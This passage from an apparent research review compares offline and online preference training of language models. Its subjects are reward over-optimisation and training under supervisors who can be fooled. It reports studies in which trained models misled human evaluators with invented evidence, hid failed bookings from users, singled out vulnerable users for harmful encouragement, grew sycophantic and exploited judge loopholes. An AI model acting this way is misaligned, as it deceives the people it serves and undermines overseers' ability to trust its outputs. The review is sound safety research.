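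With all three losses, win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. When β was small, most 6.9-billion-parameter runs peaked after a quarter of the pass and then declined as they drifted further. The smallest model drifted furthest and began to over-optimise almost immediately. IPO runs drifted less than runs with the other two losses, and at 6.9 billion parameters their win rate hardly fell, as one might expect from a loss with a finite target.

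The curve from Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence fitted about as well as their curve, so the fit is little evidence that PPO and DPO over-optimise for the same reason. A developer could not have predicted the decline from the usual training statistics, because among models of the same size, both the loss and the implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs were only weakly related to the win rate.

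This experiment differed from the original design in that people labelled the training pairs but GPT-4 judged the results. Some of the decline could therefore reflect human tastes that GPT-4 does not share. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by training Llama 3.2 3B on the same summarisation task with one gold reward model that both labelled the pairs and judged the results. With β at 0.01, DPO's win rate still peaked after 30 to 40% of the data and then fell. Adding a supervised loss on the chosen answers or a length penalty did not prevent this.

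Their explanation starts from the DPO loss on one pair. If *h* is the log-ratio gap between the chosen and rejected answers, then near the start of training the loss is approximately

$$\log 2 - \frac{\beta h}{2} + \frac{\beta^2 h^2}{8}$$

The middle term widens the gap, and the squared term limits it. When the current policy generates the answers, the squared term affects training in the same way as a KL penalty. With stored answers, this is true only while the policy is close to the reference policy. Further away, the squared term can push probability towards answers outside the dataset.

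Nguyen and colleagues therefore weight each pair by how much more or less likely its two answers have become, with a cap on the weight. In the worked DPO example, the log-probabilities of the two answers fell by 1 and 7, so the pair's weight would be *e*⁻⁸, or about 0.0003. Such a pair has almost no effect on training, because the current policy would hardly ever write both answers. On the summarisation task, the weighting worked like automatic early stopping and held the policy at a KL divergence of about 30. On Anthropic's conversations, it raised the win rate against the chosen answers from 71.1% to 74.0%, with GPT-4 as judge.

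### Answers that grow longer

Length is an easy form of over-optimisation to measure. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train Pythia 2.8B separately on Anthropic's conversations and the Reddit dataset. Chosen answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in Anthropic's conversations, and 37.9 and 35.2 in the Reddit dataset, so the chosen answers were only 5 to 8% longer. The trained models' answers were about twice as long on average as those in the data. Smaller values of β produced longer answers.

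As a correction, Park and colleagues subtract a fixed amount α per token from the reward. Following the DPO derivation with this new reward adds one term to the gap inside the loss:

$$\alpha\,\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)$$

If α is 0.01 and the chosen answer is 20 tokens longer than the rejected one, the term adds 0.2 to the gap, so the pair starts with a weight of 0.45 instead of 0.5. If it is 20 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.55. So the policy learns more from pairs in which the shorter answer won.

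At the same β, the correction shortened answers without a significant change in win rate. Its benefit was clearer between models with similar answer lengths. Corrected models with a small β wrote answers about as long as those of ordinary DPO with β at 0.5, but their win rates were up to 20% higher on conversations and 15% higher on summaries. GPT-4 was the judge here too, and it tends to prefer long answers. Park and colleagues cite an earlier test in which its win rates correlated at 0.96 with the number of different tokens in a model's answers. Because of this bias, the win rates probably understate the harm done by extra length.

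Length explains only part of the over-optimisation. When Rafailov and colleagues applied the same correction to the 2.8-billion-parameter model, it still over-optimised, perhaps more than before. They also found that length predicted the implicit reward best in small models and in models that had stayed close to the reference policy. They suggest that models rely more on simple features of the data when they have limited capacity or can't move far from the reference policy.

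These experiments show that DPO over-optimises, often within one pass through the data. None of them included PPO, so they don't show whether DPO over-optimises more than PPO does.

### The same loss offline and online

Tang and colleagues directly compared offline and online training on four datasets: Reddit summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness conversations, Anthropic's harmlessness conversations, and votes from Chatbot Arena. An 11-billion-parameter gold judge relabelled every pair. The offline policies trained on these labels with the IPO loss. The online policies used the same loss on pairs of answers they generated during training. A proxy judge, trained on the gold judge's labels, chose the better answer in each pair. The proxy and most of the policies had 770 million parameters.

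Both online and offline training over-optimised, but online training reached a higher peak on all four datasets, with a larger lead on summaries and helpfulness than on the other two. Better tuning probably doesn't explain this lead, because the team used the same settings for all the online runs, while for offline training they varied the learning rate, the regularisation and the number of steps, and pooled the results.

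They then tested five possible reasons for the gap:

| Possible reason | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online data cover more answers | Train offline on all the pairs from an online run, in random order | Little improvement, except on Chatbot Arena |
| The stored answers are too poor | Train offline on pairs written by the final online policy | Only slightly better than the starting model |
| The proxy ranks pairs more accurately than an offline policy does | Compare policies' accuracy on pairs with the quality of their answers | The proxy was more accurate, but a policy's accuracy did not predict its quality |
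| Contrastive losses suit offline training badly | Fine-tune on the better answer in each pair instead | The gap remained, except on Chatbot Arena |
| The policies are too small | Train policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters | The gap narrowed slowly, with unclear results on Chatbot Arena |

The shuffling test is the most informative. Training on the saved pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, because the same model receives the same updates. Shuffling the pairs slightly did no harm, but putting them in random order removed most of their benefit. Pairs therefore seem to help most when they resemble what the policy would write at that point in training. This would also explain why excellent answers from the final online policy were of little use to a model just starting out. In another test, offline training worked better when the starting model had written at least one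 answer in each pair.

Coverage still matters, though. With fine-tuning on the better answers instead of IPO, shuffled online pairs worked about as well as online training. With IPO, larger policies also gained more from the shuffled pairs on two of the three tasks.

Offline policies ranked 60 to 70% of the stored pairs correctly, while online policies ranked fewer than half correctly but still wrote better answers. An online policy trains on answers that keep changing, so it may never become good at ranking any fixed set. The proxy became less accurate as the online policy moved away from the stored answers, which partly explains why online training eventually over-optimised.

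Both arms used IPO, so the experiment doesn't show how PPO would have done. PPO has no finite target, so it might exploit the same proxy sooner. The offline arm might also have done worse with DPO, since Rafailov and colleagues found IPO less prone to over-optimisation. All the prompts came from the training data, so the experiment doesn't test new prompts.

### How much the explicit preference model contributes

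Tang and colleagues found no link between a policy's ranking accuracy and the quality of its answers. An explicit preference model may still help by supplying better targets. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) tested this in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, using a gold judge built from Mistral 7B to relabel Anthropic's conversations. They trained a preference model on these labels, starting from the same fine-tuned Pythia model as the policy. The preference model estimated the gold judge's preferences more accurately than DPO's implicit reward did.

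They then passed the preference model's estimates to DPO without generating any new answers. Ordinary DPO treats every chosen answer as certain to be better. Their method, DP3O, sets the target to a weighted average of 100% and the preference model's estimate. If the estimate is 60% and the weights are equal, the target is 80%. Widening the gap in implicit rewards beyond 1.39 then increases the loss.

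The team also repeated the experiment with some of the labels flipped at random. The table gives win rates against the fine-tuned starting model, according to the gold judge, for Pythia 2.8B:

| Labels flipped | DPO | DP3O | Iterative DPO, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6% | 82.7% | 84.3% |
| 30% | 66.0% | 71.4% | 67.2% |
| 45% | 52.1% | 54.2% | 16.8% |

With clean labels, DP3O closed 71% of the gap between DPO and iterative DPO. It closed only 40% when win rates were measured against the dataset's chosen answers, where DPO scored 47.9%, DP3O 53.2% and iterative DPO 61.1%. A good part of iterative training's advantage therefore seems to come from the preference model, and fresh answers may account for the rest. Softer targets alone are not enough, since two methods that soften every label by the same amount did worse than DPO on clean data, and DP3O did worse when an implicit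 reward supplied the estimates.

The gains were smaller on AlpacaEval 2, where DP3O's length-controlled win rate exceeded DPO's by 2.5 points for Mistral 7B and 1.1 points for Llama 3 8B. SimPO's lead over DPO had been larger with the same base models and preference data.

In the last row of the noise table, where 45% of the labels were flipped, offline DPO was still slightly better than the starting model, but iterative DPO was far worse. In each round, iterative DPO trained on the new answers that the preference model ranked furthest apart. Because the preference model had learned almost nothing reliable, this selected for its mistakes. The win rate fell to 24.4% after one round and fell again in each of the next two. At 30% noise, iterative DPO was still slightly ahead of offline DPO, so it took very poor labels to reverse the order. Zhang and colleagues flipped labels at random, and a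 bias shared by all the labels could have a different effect.

### Online training against a poor copy of the judge

An online method can also fail when the labels are clean. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model as the gold judge and fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 as starting models. The starting model wrote several answers to each prompt. Each preference pair combined the answer the gold judge scored highest with a randomly selected one. Offline methods trained on these pairs, while online methods trained against either the gold judge itself or a reward model learned from the pairs.

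One of the online methods was RLOO. The other, online RPO, changes the policy until the differences between its implicit rewards match the differences between the scorer's rewards. The gold judge compared the results with the starting model on held-out prompts:

| Training | Win rate, 8B | Win rate, 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 70.5% | 81.7% |
| Offline SimPO | 71.6% | 79.6% |
| RLOO against the gold judge | 77.9% | 78.5% |
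| Online RPO against the gold judge | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| RLOO against the learned reward model | 57.3% | 52.6% |
| Online RPO against the learned reward model | 57.3% | 52.9% |

Online training usually won when it had access to the gold judge. When it used a learned reward model instead, it barely improved on the starting model and trailed offline DPO by 13 points at 8 billion parameters and 29 points at 70 billion. The learned reward kept rising during these runs while the gold reward fell. Sun and colleagues used the gold judge to choose the best checkpoint from each run, so a developer without one might have done worse.

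This result contradicts that of Tang and colleagues, whose online policies also trained against a learned proxy but still beat the offline ones. The data may explain the difference. Here the starting model wrote all the offline answers, a setup that Tang and colleagues found helps offline training. Each pair also contained the best of several answers, so DPO had strong examples to learn from. The reward model may also have been poor. Sun and colleagues did not try to find the best way to train it, and conclude that a straightforward reward model trained on the preference pairs is probably not good enough. They did not test PPO or compare methods at matched KL, and they ran each method only once at 70 billion parameters.

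SimPO and DPO performed similarly at both sizes, so the experiment gives no reason to expect a large difference from dropping the reference policy when the starting model writes the answers and someone picks the checkpoint using the true scores.

*Pessimism's Paradox* reports that a more cautious offline stage leads to more reward hacking in a later online stage, but its evidence is weak. The experiment trained Qwen3-14B on UltraFeedback with DPO at β values of 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38, where a higher β is more cautious. Each model then trained online on GSM8K problems against a proxy reward, the average score of three small reward models. The true reward was based on whether final answers were correct. To measure hacking, the paper rescales both rewards by their starting values and adds up the gap between them whenever the proxy is higher. This measure rose with β, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8.

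Three results would fall in that order by chance one time in six. For most of the training, the gap was negative because the rescaled proxy reward was below the rescaled accuracy, the reverse of what reward hacking would produce. In the run with the lowest β, the gap reached about minus three million, probably because the calculation divided by a starting value near zero. The online penalty for drifting also grew with β, so the runs differed in both stages.

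The proposed mechanism also has problems. According to *Pessimism's Paradox*, a higher β makes the policy's answers less varied, which makes the reward models easier to exploit. But the measured entropy was almost the same for all three models, and the proof in the appendix shows entropy rising with β. The experiment is a reason to test combining offline and online training, but not to prefer a low β.

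### What a simulated judge leaves out

A gold judge is cheap to run and its scores are consistent, which makes small effects visible. In one run by Sun and colleagues, the gold reward rose steadily while scores on MT-Bench, a common chat benchmark, fluctuated too much to show any trend. Human supervisors are less consistent and can also be wrong.

When the gold judge both labels the pairs and defines the truth, its labels are correct by definition, so any decline in its score must come from a reward that fits the labels poorly or from probability moving to answers the judge never compared. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their design, because it leaves out the difference between what people choose and what they want. Their example is a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

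The gold judge defines answer quality in these experiments, so a method that satisfies it better produces better answers. With a fallible supervisor, the same skill could make a method better at exploiting the supervisor's errors. People can be misled by the models they are training, so the higher online peaks that Tang and colleagues found can't show which method is safer when people are the judges.

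The gold judge may also resemble the proxy too closely. Both are usually neural networks trained on similar text, and Gao and colleagues warned that such models' scores may be strongly correlated. If both overrate the same kind of answer, the policy can exploit the shared error while the gold score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that can.

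## Experiments with supervisors who can be fooled

Studies of fallible supervisors measure approval and quality separately, unlike the gold-judge experiments. A person, a simulated user or an AI judge supplies the training signal, errors included, and the researchers check the trained model's answers against something more reliable, such as an answer key or a full set of program tests.

Most of these studies use a single training method. They can show that the method is vulnerable, but only a few show whether another would have done better under the same supervisor.

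### People who approve wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models with PPO and had people judge the results. In one task, the model answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem from APPS. The answers were judged by 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question. The programs were judged by 10 students who knew Python, who had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

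The training rewards imitated such evaluators. For questions, the team used one reward model trained on general votes from Chatbot Arena and another trained on earlier human verdicts about similar arguments. They had too few human verdicts on programs, but a pilot study had shown that evaluators mostly ran two or three simple tests. The team therefore rewarded a program if it passed the problem's two easiest tests. This rule correlated with an evaluator's verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 between two evaluators.

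| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% / 48.2% | 46.7% / 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% / 58.5% | 41.0% / 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% / 45.7% | 29.6% / 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. On programs, approval and the error rate rose by almost the same amount, so nearly all the additional approvals went to wrong programs. The last column covers only problems that both models got wrong, so differences in correctness don't affect the comparison.

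Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. Nor do a few gullible people, since between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more errors after the model was trained. The trained model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more plausible evidence. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed the tests that evaluators wrote themselves, although training had never used those tests. The model learned these behaviors from a stand-in for human judgment, and they also worked on people.

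In a control experiment, the team ran PPO with a correct reward, based on the answer key for questions and on every available test for programs. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell, and approval of wrong outputs increased much less than in the main runs. This suggests that the flawed reward, not PPO itself, caused the larger increase in the main runs. The control is cleaner for programs than for questions, because the correct reward for questions did not depend on the argument and so did not train the model to argue persuasively for either right or wrong answers.

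These experiments test the errors that a model finds through sampling, although in the question-answering task the scorer had also learned some of its errors from human labels. Wen and colleagues did not train a model with DPO on the same judgments, so their results don't show that DPO would have misled people less. The models, Llama 2 7B and a 7B version of DeepSeek-Coder, are now old.

### Different methods under the same supervisor

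*RLHS* (2025) is one of the few studies to test PPO, DPO and SimPO with the same flawed supervisor. The supervisor is a simulated marketplace user who rates the model's help before finding out how well it served them. The study compares these ratings with how well the user actually fared (their true utility).

When the user rated the help immediately, PPO gave the user significantly lower true utility than DPO (*p* = 0.00011). The gap between rating and true utility was also wider with PPO (*p* = 0.000067). For both methods, the gap narrowed when the user rated the help with some hindsight. SimPO was also compared as a second offline method, but these two tests cover only PPO and DPO, so they don't show how SimPO ranks.

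One would expect PPO's larger gap if sampling finds answers that please a short-sighted user and stored pairs contain few of them. Some of the difference could also come from PPO moving further from its starting model, which would give it more opportunity to fit any reward.

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) compared GRPO with DPO under an imperfect honesty check. GRPO could produce a far more deceptive model than DPO, but it produced an honest one when the check was accurate enough or the KL penalty was strong enough.

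Offline training had no such advantage in the experiment by Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, where PPO and DPO both raised the share of answers with an unwanted trait to nearly 100%. The stored preferences already favoured the trait, so DPO could learn it without sampling new answers. The results are compatible if offline training helps mainly with errors that are rare in the stored pairs. Nobody has tested this directly by varying how often one flaw appears in the pairs while keeping the supervisor and methods the same.

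### Errors that offline training learns from the labels

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied errors in Olmo 3's preference data. They asked each model 1,000 factual questions that it answered correctly, objected in 11 wordings, and counted how often it switched to a wrong answer. The 7-billion-parameter model switched 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after DPO.

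About half of the DPO data came from delta learning, with Qwen3-32B writing the chosen answers and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected ones. The supervisor is in effect a rule that the larger model's answer is better. This rule works for general quality but fails for sycophancy, because the larger model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. DPO on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, compared with 0.6% when the labels were reversed.

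The DPO loss explains how this can happen. If one model wrote all the chosen answers and another wrote all the rejected ones, the reward that fits the labels best is

$$r(y) = \log \frac{p_{\text{large}}(y)}{p_{\text{small}}(y)}$$

where each *p* is the probability that the model in question writes the answer. Training then favours whatever the large model does more often than the small one, including habits that have nothing to do with quality. Across 15 pairs of models, the logarithm of the ratio between their sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate.

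Blank and colleagues also trained the same model on the same pairs with six other offline losses, including SimPO, IPO and KTO (a method that learns from answers marked individually as good or bad). All six produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers increased sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did, presumably because it imitates the large model without also pushing away from the small one. A separate reward model trained on these pairs would have the same best fit as DPO, so in theory PPO should increase sycophancy too, but they did not test PPO.

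Inspecting the labels would not have revealed the problem. An AI judge found agreement with the user's view in 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected ones. In pairs where exactly one answer endorsed a user's false belief, that answer was chosen only 10.6% of the time. Sycophancy grew here from labels that mostly went against false agreement, whereas *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* traces it to a preference for agreement. Removing up to 60,000 pairs that a detection method had linked to the behaviour had little effect. About 75,000 randomly selected delta-learning pairs were enough to produce the full increase.

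The source of the answers affected sycophancy more than the use of DPO did. Tülu 3's developers drew answers from many models and had GPT choose between them, and sycophancy fell slightly during the DPO stage. When Blank and colleagues replaced those answers with delta-learning pairs for the same prompts, sycophancy more than doubled.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) reaches a milder conclusion after measuring sycophancy at each training stage of SmolLM3, Tülu 3 and Olmo 3. On SycEval, preference training lowered regressive sycophancy, in which a model gives up a correct answer, for SmolLM3 and Tülu 3, but raised it by 3.3 percentage points for Olmo 3. That was a relative increase of 5.5%, so the rate was already about 60% before DPO, compared with 12% on Blank and colleagues' test. The two tests evidently apply very different amounts of pressure, and a model that already gives in most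 of the time has less room to get worse.

On another measure, DPO added 7.2 points for Tülu 3 and 2.2 for Olmo 3. Olmo 3's largest increase, 11.7 points, came in the last stage, online reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. That stage differs from DPO in prompts, reward and method, so the larger increase is not evidence that online training itself causes more sycophancy. Together, the two papers suggest that preference pairs can teach a model to give in to users, but that the size of the effect depends on who wrote the answers and how one measures the result.

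*Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) used models as small as GPT-2 to label preferences for Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Models trained with SimPO and DPO both showed what the paper calls weak-to-strong deception, where the stronger model behaves well on matters its supervisor understands and badly on matters the supervisor doesn't. With the weakest supervisors, the SimPO-trained models were less accurate than the models that had labelled their data.

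### When a supervisor is too unreliable for DPO

A strong pull towards the reference policy should protect a model from a supervisor's errors, but it also limits how much the model can improve. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) shows that this trade-off is harder to manage when the demonstrations are unreliable too. A small model wrote the demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning, and a classifier built on the same small model chose between pairs of answers. The researchers then trained a larger model on the demonstrations and ran several rounds of DPO, with new answers from the latest policy in each round. The tasks were school mathematics, database queries and following instructions safely.

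Supervised fine-tuning worked fairly well, and the larger model outperformed the small one that had supervised it. DPO then added little or nothing, and sometimes made the model worse. To find out why, Ye and colleagues replaced the classifier on the mathematics task with an oracle that always picked the better answer. With the oracle, DPO improved the model even when it started from the same flawed demonstrations, so the failure came from the comparisons and not from the starting model alone.

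The best value of β depended on the source of the comparisons. With the oracle, smaller values gave better results, and policies that moved further from the starting model gained more accuracy. Small values made the model worse when the comparisons came from the unreliable classifier, and only a narrow range of large values improved it. But a β large enough to prevent the policy from learning the classifier's errors also kept it too close to the starting model to unlearn the errors in its demonstrations. A developer who doesn't know how reliable the supervisor is has no easy way to choose between a small β and a large one.

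SimPO has no equivalent setting, and Ye and colleagues did not test whether a lower learning rate or stopping early would limit the damage instead.

Their alternative, iterative label refinement, uses the comparisons to improve the demonstrations. The supervisor compares an original demonstration with one the model wrote, and the model's version replaces the original if the supervisor prefers it. Supervised fine-tuning on the revised set then produces the next model. This method kept improving from round to round and beat DPO on all three kinds of task. It also beat DPO when people working under time limits supplied the demonstrations and comparisons for a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

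Ye and colleagues attribute the advantage to larger updates without over-optimisation. Another likely reason is that a wrong comparison does less harm in fine-tuning on demonstrations than in DPO. It adds one poor example to the demonstrations being imitated, whereas DPO keeps a large weight on wrong labels that the policy has not yet fitted.

The experiments test the effects of errors in the labels and errors carried between rounds, but they don't separate the two. They also don't include PPO, which the team decided not to use because DPO needs less compute and is more stable. The same trade-off would arise in setting PPO's KL penalty.

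### Offline losses on repeated user feedback

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran KTO in repeated rounds, much as Ye and colleagues ran DPO. In each round, the latest policy talked to simulated users, and KTO trained it on the conversations that received especially good or bad feedback. Computing KTO's loss doesn't require sampling from the policy, so these experiments show what an offline loss does when it is repeatedly given new answers from the latest policy.

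The starting model was Llama 3 8B Instruct, which already had safety training. The team built four kinds of conversation:

| Conversation | The supervisor's weakness | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talking about a personal problem | Users like encouragement, even of harmful wishes | To encourage them |
| Booking a ticket | Users can't see that the booking system has failed | To hide the failure |
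| Advice on a risky choice | Users who make the choice enjoy it at first | To play down the risks |
| Political questions | Users like agreement | To agree with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme, although the original model had shown almost none of it in most settings. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters changed in the same way. Random sampling was the policy's only way to discover what users would reward, so a few rounds of it were enough to find answers that conflicted with the model's earlier safety training.

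The policy also learned to single out users. In one version of the first setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, and their background information hinted that they were gullible or dependent. The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in those users and behaved properly with the rest. The feedback was about 98% reliable on average, but training learns a separate distribution of answers for each prompt, so feedback that is wrong for one recognisable group can corrupt the answers to that group however good the rest of the feedback is. Paid labellers are harder to target, because the policy usually gets no information about who will judge its answers.

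The safeguards that Williams and colleagues tried only partly worked. Mixing in safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of each round's training data. Using another AI model to veto harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking task, however, the policy stopped lying about the booking and began steering users away from making one, which is harder to detect.

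The trained and original models often scored the same on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, including when 2% of users were vulnerable. Adding safety data improved the test scores but left most of the harmful behaviour in place, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the problem was solved.

These results concern errors found by sampling and errors carried between rounds. Williams and colleagues expect any method to produce the same behaviour because the feedback causes it, and early runs with another algorithm gave similar results. But they didn't test training only on stored conversations, so the experiments don't show how much of the harm a single offline run would have caused. Language models also simulated all the users, some in deliberately unrealistic ways. Wen and colleagues provide better evidence that real people can be misled, although in a less harmful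 setting.

### Which of a judge's errors a policy finds

An AI judge may accept many kinds of worthless answer, and a policy will usually exploit only one or two. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on mathematics problems, with an AI judge comparing each answer with the correct one. Before training, they measured two things for each of 14 known patterns of worthless answer: how often the policy wrote it and how often the judge accepted it. Multiplying both rates by the number of answers sampled per step gives what they call the pattern's exposure:

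$$\text{exposure} = N \times P(\text{policy writes the pattern}) \times P(\text{judge accepts it})$$

With 256 answers per step, a pattern that appears in 1% of answers and passes 80% of the time has an exposure of about 2, meaning training rewards it about twice per step.

Without intervention, the policy hardly ever wrote these patterns, which appeared in 19 of 174,760 answers. Three of the 36 main runs were controls that started from such a policy, and in those runs it did not exploit the judge's errors during the 300 steps. For the other 33 runs, Lyu and colleagues made the patterns more common beforehand. They counted exploitation as beginning when the share of wrong answers that followed a pattern and fooled the judge had risen by at least five percentage points at two successive checks.

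By this measure, 12 of the 36 runs led to exploitation. In all 12, the pattern with the highest exposure took hold first. The judge's acceptance rate alone would have identified that pattern in six runs, and the policy's own rate in two. Exploitation also began earlier when exposure was higher. The line fitted to these runs predicts a start at about step 138 for an exposure of 2 and step 67 for an exposure of 4. In six later runs with only two patterns added, exploitation began between steps 40 and 60, somewhat earlier than predicted.

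A much larger judge, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, wrongly accepted essentially one pattern, but did so on 85% of problems. In a run where that pattern made up only 0.3% of the fine-tuning examples, the policy rarely sampled it and never came to exploit it, as the team had predicted before training. This result is the clearest support for the idea that a scorer's error does harm in online training only once the policy writes answers that trigger it.

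The judge's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of safety. Of two related judges, the one with 97.9% accuracy led to exploitation in all three runs on hard problems, while the one with 93.3% accuracy did so in only one. The more accurate judge was more likely to accept the patterns that this policy wrote. Fixing one error at a time also helped little. When the team blocked the pattern that had taken over in an earlier run and repeated that run, another pattern took over, and exploitation began only 10 or 20 steps later than before.

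All 12 cases occurred on hard problems, which the original policy solved once or twice in eight attempts. The likely cause is that GRPO gives each accepted answer a larger advantage when the judge accepts fewer answers in the group. Accepted answers had advantages of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones. Training therefore reinforces a worthless answer that fools the judge most strongly on problems the model rarely solves.

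In most of the study's runs, the added patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than ordinary data would contain, although the six later runs used only 3 to 4%. Training had no KL penalty, which may have made exploitation easier. The study tested only one small policy and one method. For DPO, the comparable quantity would be how often the pattern appears among the stored answers and wins its comparison, but nobody has run that experiment.

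*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports online runs against judges with planted biases. When models exploited these biases, the biased judge's score kept rising while an unbiased judge's score levelled off or fell. On instruction following, models trained under a biased judge scored between 23.7 and 27.3, against 33.3 for the model trained under an unbiased one. On medical questions, the scores were 36.1 to 44.4, against 47.4. The paper found no exploitation in two settings, so a judge's bias doesn't always carry over to the model.

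### Differences among online algorithms

Online methods do not all exploit a bad reward equally. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, compared three of them on Qwen3-VL models, which answer questions about images. Besides GRPO and RLOO, they used DAPO, a variant of GRPO with separate clipping limits for raising and lowering probabilities. The reward was an extreme stress test that paid for one fixed refusal and penalised every other answer, whatever the question. A much larger model then judged what share of each policy's answers exploited the reward:

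| Algorithm | Share of answers exploiting the reward, 2 to 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 48–53% |
| RLOO | 67–68% |
| DAPO | 67% at 2 billion, 49% at 4 billion, 46% at 8 billion |

GRPO was the most consistent, while DAPO went from about as bad as RLOO to slightly better than GRPO as the models grew. With the smallest model, RLOO also reached a high reward soonest and GRPO latest. Since this reward had nothing in it worth learning, a more effective optimiser would do more damage. The ranking may therefore reflect how fast each algorithm learns, and a longer GRPO run might have done as much damage as RLOO, so the ranking is weak support for Yao and colleagues' advice to prefer GRPO whenever a reward is doubtful.

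The quality of the reward made a difference of similar size. In separate runs on safety questions, using a reward that took account of the reference answer, instead of one based mainly on the answer's form, cut exploitation from 42.6% to 25.5% in the smallest model and from 18.3% to 11.9% in a 32-billion-parameter model. Adding a crude keyword check for visual evidence made exploitation slightly more common at every size, because the policy could mention the right objects without having used the image.

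On questions about charts, a check by a capable AI judge lowered exploitation from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues conclude that a check's reliability matters more than how much information it adds. Their comparison alone can't establish this, because the task changes along with the checker. They did not test PPO or any offline method, so the differences in the table can't be compared with any gap between online and offline training.

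## What developers' training recipes and incidents show

Many of the recipes that developers of released models have published since 2024 use both DPO and online reinforcement learning, in separate stages. An AI judge usually picks the better answer in each preference pair for DPO, while programs that check answers supply most of the rewards for reinforcement learning.

A training recipe shows what one team found to work with its own data, budget and benchmarks. Recipes are weaker evidence about a method than the controlled benchmark comparisons because they also differ in starting model, scale and judge. Ablations, in which a team removes or replaces one part of its recipe, come closer to a controlled test. The table covers three open recipes. The newest, *Apertus 1.5* (2026), describes Swiss models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

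| Model | Order of stages | Answers in the preference pairs | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | supervised fine-tuning, offline DPO, PPO | from a pool of models, including Tülu 3 itself | GPT-4o |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | supervised fine-tuning, offline DPO, a variant of GRPO | half from a large and a small Qwen3 model, half from a pool of models | a rule favouring the larger model; GPT-4.1 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, online DPO, charter training | from the current policy | Qwen3.6-27B |
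| Apertus 1.5 70B | supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, offline DPO, online DPO | from 24 models, then from the current policy | Qwen3-235B, then Qwen3.6-27B |

People did not label the pairs in any of these recipes.

### DPO before reinforcement learning

For *Tulu 3*, GPT-4o rated four answers to each prompt from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average became the chosen one, and a random lower-rated answer became the rejected one. In a smaller test, replacing GPT-4o with any of four other judges changed the trained model's average score by at most 0.7 points.

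Most of the improvement in average benchmark scores came from DPO. It raised the 8B model's average over 12 benchmarks from 60.6 to 64.7, and PPO then raised it to 65.1. At 70 billion parameters, DPO raised the average from 72.6 to 76.2, and PPO did not raise it further. However, PPO trained only on mathematics problems and on instructions that a program could check, with a reward of 10 for success and 0 otherwise. The 8B model's GSM8K score rose from 84.3 to 87.6 during PPO. Its safety score fell from 93.1 to 87.2 during DPO, and to 85.5 after PPO.

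The team also tried adding a reward model's scores to the program's verdicts, but the verdicts alone worked better on GSM8K. Weaker KL penalties let the policy drift further from the reference model, which usually lowered its average score across all the benchmarks.

*Olmo 3* contains the clearest test of whether both stages are worth having. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with each combination and averaged its scores on ten benchmarks:

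| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 70.1 |
| With DPO | 72.7 |
| With reinforcement learning | 71.9 |
| With DPO, then reinforcement learning | 74.1 |

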